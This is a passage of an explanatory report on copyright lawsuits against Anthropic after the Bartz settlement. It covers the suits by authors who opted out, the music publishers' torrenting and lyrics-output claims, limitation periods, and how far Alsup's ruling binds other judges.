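- Owners of books missing from the Works List can also sue over the downloads. An Italian publisher could do this if Anthropic took one of its books from LibGen and nobody had registered the book in the United States.
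- Anyone can bring an output claim, including an owner who took the settlement money. The music company BMG is suing over lyrics in Claude's answers.
- Anyone can sue over what Anthropic did after 25 August 2025. A historian who accepted a payment could sue if Anthropic copied her book again that October to train a new model.

The historian would have to prove when Anthropic made the copy. Anthropic might have trained a model released in November 2025 on copies it made before the August cut-off.

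In the music publishers' first case, Anthropic answers the claim over Claude's output by arguing that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). If judges accept that, a novelist whose chapter turns up in Claude's answers may have to prove that Anthropic was responsible for a user's infringement, which is harder than proving that the company itself copied the chapter. Anthropic has also asked Judge Eumi Lee to dismiss the part of BMG's output claim that concerns newer Claude models. The hearing is set for 24 February 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026).

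According to the official settlement website, opting out was the only way to keep the claims the settlement resolved. An opt-out applied to the whole book, so if an author opted out, her publisher also lost its share of the payment.

### The suit led by John Carreyrou

Carreyrou and five other writers, Lisa Barretta, Philip Shishkin, Jane Adams, Matthew Sack and Michael Kochin, sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Perplexity on 22 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reported that the writers accused the companies of a "deliberate act of theft". xAI replied, "Legacy Media Lies," and Perplexity said it doesn't index books.

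The writers allege that the companies copied their books from the pirate sites LibGen, Z-Library and OceanofPDF to train language models. They sued as individuals and not on behalf of a class, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors File New Lawsuit Against AI Companies Seeking More Money*.

Faisal (2026) wrote in *Pulitzer Winner John Carreyrou Sues Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity* that the plaintiffs turned down about $3,000 a book because they thought it far too small. Each company allegedly made its own copies, so an author could recover the $150,000 maximum from each of the six, or $900,000 for one book. To get that much, the author would have to win against all six companies and be awarded the maximum by a jury each time. An author who won only the usual minimum of $750 from Anthropic would have received more from the settlement.

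Some authors may not have understood this choice. Writer Beware reported that a firm called ClaimsHero recruited clients by advertising a higher payout but did not make clear enough that signing up authorised it to opt them out of the settlement. The firm later had to change its advertising.

The lawsuit continues, but a federal judge sided with the companies and told the writers to sue Anthropic, Apple, Google, Perplexity, Nvidia and xAI separately, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. The case against Meta is also continuing separately. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Anthropic and OpenAI give the plaintiffs in that case and two others evidence about torrenting, licensing and the market for books. Judge Chhabria had ruled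 against an earlier group of authors largely because they lacked evidence of harm to that market.

In the case against Anthropic, the two sides agreed in October to hold private mediation by 14 June 2027. PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026) points out that the court's rules require them to choose a process of this kind, so agreeing to mediate is not a sign of a deal. Nobody has yet ruled on whether the downloads infringed separately from the training. Faisal's November 2026 article presents the lawsuit as new, but the suit dates from December 2025.

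### Other authors who opted out

A much larger group sued Anthropic, Dario Amodei and Ben Mann in 2026, with an author named Thomas William Shakespeare as lead plaintiff. In its announcement, which Eagle Country published as *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, the group mentions nearly 500 works and seeks a jury trial and up to $150,000 for each work. By October the suit involved 102 authors and 875 works, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic's reply* (2026). The total for those works would be about $131 million at the maximum, or about $2.7 million at the settlement's rate.

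Anthropic has asked the judge to dismiss the case, mostly in a way that would let the authors correct their complaint and try again. It says the settlement covers eight of the works, because they are on the Works List but not on the list of opt-outs, and that 67 of the works are registered to someone else. It also says the authors cannot sue over uploading because they have identified "no work, no recipient, and no completed transfer".

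#### Are the claims too late?

The three-year limit on copyright suits is a more serious problem. Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reported Anthropic's argument that the limit bars opt-out authors' claims. If the three years began when Anthropic torrented LibGen in June 2021 and PiLiMi in July 2022, the deadlines passed in June 2024 and July 2025.

A class action normally pauses the time limit for suing for the people it covers. The *Bartz* authors filed theirs on 19 August 2024, early enough to help with claims over the PiLiMi downloads but about two months too late for claims over LibGen. Authors suing over the LibGen downloads need the discovery rule, which starts the time limit only when a copyright owner learns of the infringement or should have learned of it.

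Anthropic answers that the authors devoted one sentence to the discovery rule for all 875 works. It also argues that *Bartz* did not pause the statute of limitations for claims about the central library, because the *Bartz* complaint never mentioned one.

Treating the downloads as a separate infringement has a drawback for authors, because the downloads are Anthropic's oldest copies and the time to sue over them runs out first. An author suing over a training copy made in 2024 doesn't have this problem, but under Alsup's reasoning that copy was fair use.

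The discovery rule will probably get the authors past this stage. Anthropic had disclosed few of its sources before the *Bartz* lawsuit, and an author could hardly have known in 2021 that Mann was torrenting her book. The judge had not ruled on the motion by 9 October and could decide it without considering whether downloading is separate from training.

#### Angie Cruz and Daniel Gilbert

Angie Cruz and 27 other authors and rights holders who opted out have brought another suit, *Cruz v. Anthropic*, according to an AI-written summary posted by Pascal. *After Opting Out Of Bartz, Authors File New Suit Against Anthropic* (Mealey's, 2026) is probably about the same suit. The plaintiffs accuse Anthropic of infringing their copyrights, contributing to infringement by others and removing copyright information from their works. There is no known ruling on the downloads.

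Daniel Gilbert is suing Anthropic alone and without a lawyer in Massachusetts. He co-wrote *Hacking World of Warcraft* (2007), and his claim concerns the copy Anthropic took from LibGen, according to PayAuthors' *An author who opted out of the Bartz settlement sues Anthropic* (2026). The court has not reached the question of separate infringement and may not for some time. Motions that could decide the case without a trial are due by 26 November 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge sets a schedule in an opt-out author's solo suit* (2026).

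### Songbooks in the pirate libraries

Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over the lyrics to 499 songs. They say they later learned from Alsup's rulings that the company had torrented songbooks containing their music from pirate libraries. In August 2025, they asked Lee to let them add the torrenting to their case.

Anthropic thought the publishers were too late to change their complaint, because the deadline had passed in December 2024. In a September 2025 filing, Anthropic (2025) also noted that the publishers had opposed linking their case to *Bartz*, arguing that theirs involved other sources, such as YouTube and lyrics websites.

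Lee refused the publishers' request on 8 October 2025. She gave her reasons aloud at the hearing but did not repeat them in her written order, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). Her refusal kept the downloads out of that case but did not decide whether they were lawful.

#### The second lawsuit

The publishers filed a separate suit against Anthropic, Amodei and Mann on 28 January 2026. Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) lists 714 songs, including "Sweet Caroline" and "Wild Horses", that the publishers say Anthropic torrented in songbooks and sheet music. They allege that Amodei approved the downloads even though he had called LibGen "sketchy" and an internal team had called it a "blatant violation of copyright".

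The publishers call each download "a standalone act of unmistakable, irredeemable infringement", whether or not Anthropic later trained on the file. This resembles Alsup's broader view of piracy, which he said he did not need to decide *Bartz*. But the publishers also rely on his narrower ground that Anthropic was building a permanent library, so Lee could reject the first argument and still accept the second.

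The music publishers are seeking up to $150,000 a song. Torrenting accounts for little of the total of more than $3 billion, although Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* describes the whole claim as being over torrenting. The 714 songs on the torrenting list would come to at most $107 million, but the publishers say that list is incomplete. The rest comes from a second list of 20,517 songs, which they say Anthropic copied to train newer models and which Claude can reproduce.

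#### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic's arguments in the two sets of cases are in tension. It told Alsup that downloading and training were parts of one activity, but according to the publishers, it told Lee that torrenting had nothing to do with their claims about training and would "fundamentally transform" the case.

Anthropic can partly reconcile the two positions, because the first music case was about lyrics it had gathered elsewhere. But the more it separates the torrented books from Claude, the harder it becomes to excuse the downloads as a step in training. The publishers also point out that Anthropic now denies training any commercial Claude model on books from LibGen or PiLiMi. To excuse the downloads that way, the company would have to rely on the models it trained for research and never released.

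In August 2026, Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the claim about Claude's outputs and a claim about removing copyright information. On the outputs claim, it argued that the publishers had given no example of Claude reproducing any of the 20,517 songs. Anthropic has not so far asked the court to dismiss the torrenting claim against it. Amodei asked the court to dismiss the direct infringement claim against him, arguing that he had not copied anything himself. The publishers replied that an executive who directs the copying is liable for it, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026).

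Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported that on 4 November the judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to try again. The torrenting claim against Anthropic has probably survived, since the company's motion did not challenge it. If so, the court has not ruled on whether the downloads were a separate infringement.

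### Why *Bartz* persuades but does not bind

Other trial judges do not have to follow Alsup's ruling, because he had no power to overturn their decisions. Lee can adopt his reasoning or Chhabria's if it convinces her. She has good reason to read Alsup's closely, because he studied the same downloads using thousands of pages of evidence.

Carreyrou and the other authors who opted out were not parties to the case, so Alsup's ruling on training does not bind them. They cannot hold Anthropic to his ruling on the pirated library either, because he only refused to rule for Anthropic before trial, which is not a final finding against it. Both sides have to argue both questions again.

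According to Outlook Business, Anthropic has said the training ruling "remains the law today". For other authors, this is true only in the sense that no court has overturned the ruling.

The settlement carries even less weight as precedent, because Judge Martínez-Olguín only had to decide whether the deal was fair to the class. She could have approved the same $1.5 billion even if she believed Anthropic would probably have won at trial.

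The Authors Guild was therefore right to say, in *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), that the deal "sets no ceiling" on what authors can seek in other cases, but the deal doesn't set a minimum either. The Guild also said the settlement establishes that industrial-scale piracy "carries a hefty price tag". Anthropic did pay, and Carreyrou's lawyers will surely cite the figure of about $3,000 a book in mediation. But another company can still argue that its downloads were lawful, as Meta did successfully before Chhabria.

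The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, could settle the disagreement there. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the thirteen authors who lost to Meta have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, arguing that judges have already reached different results. If the Ninth Circuit took the case and ruled on the downloads, Lee and the judges hearing the Carreyrou and Shakespeare suits would have to follow its ruling. The Massachusetts court hearing Gilbert's suit would not, because its decisions are appealed to a different court.
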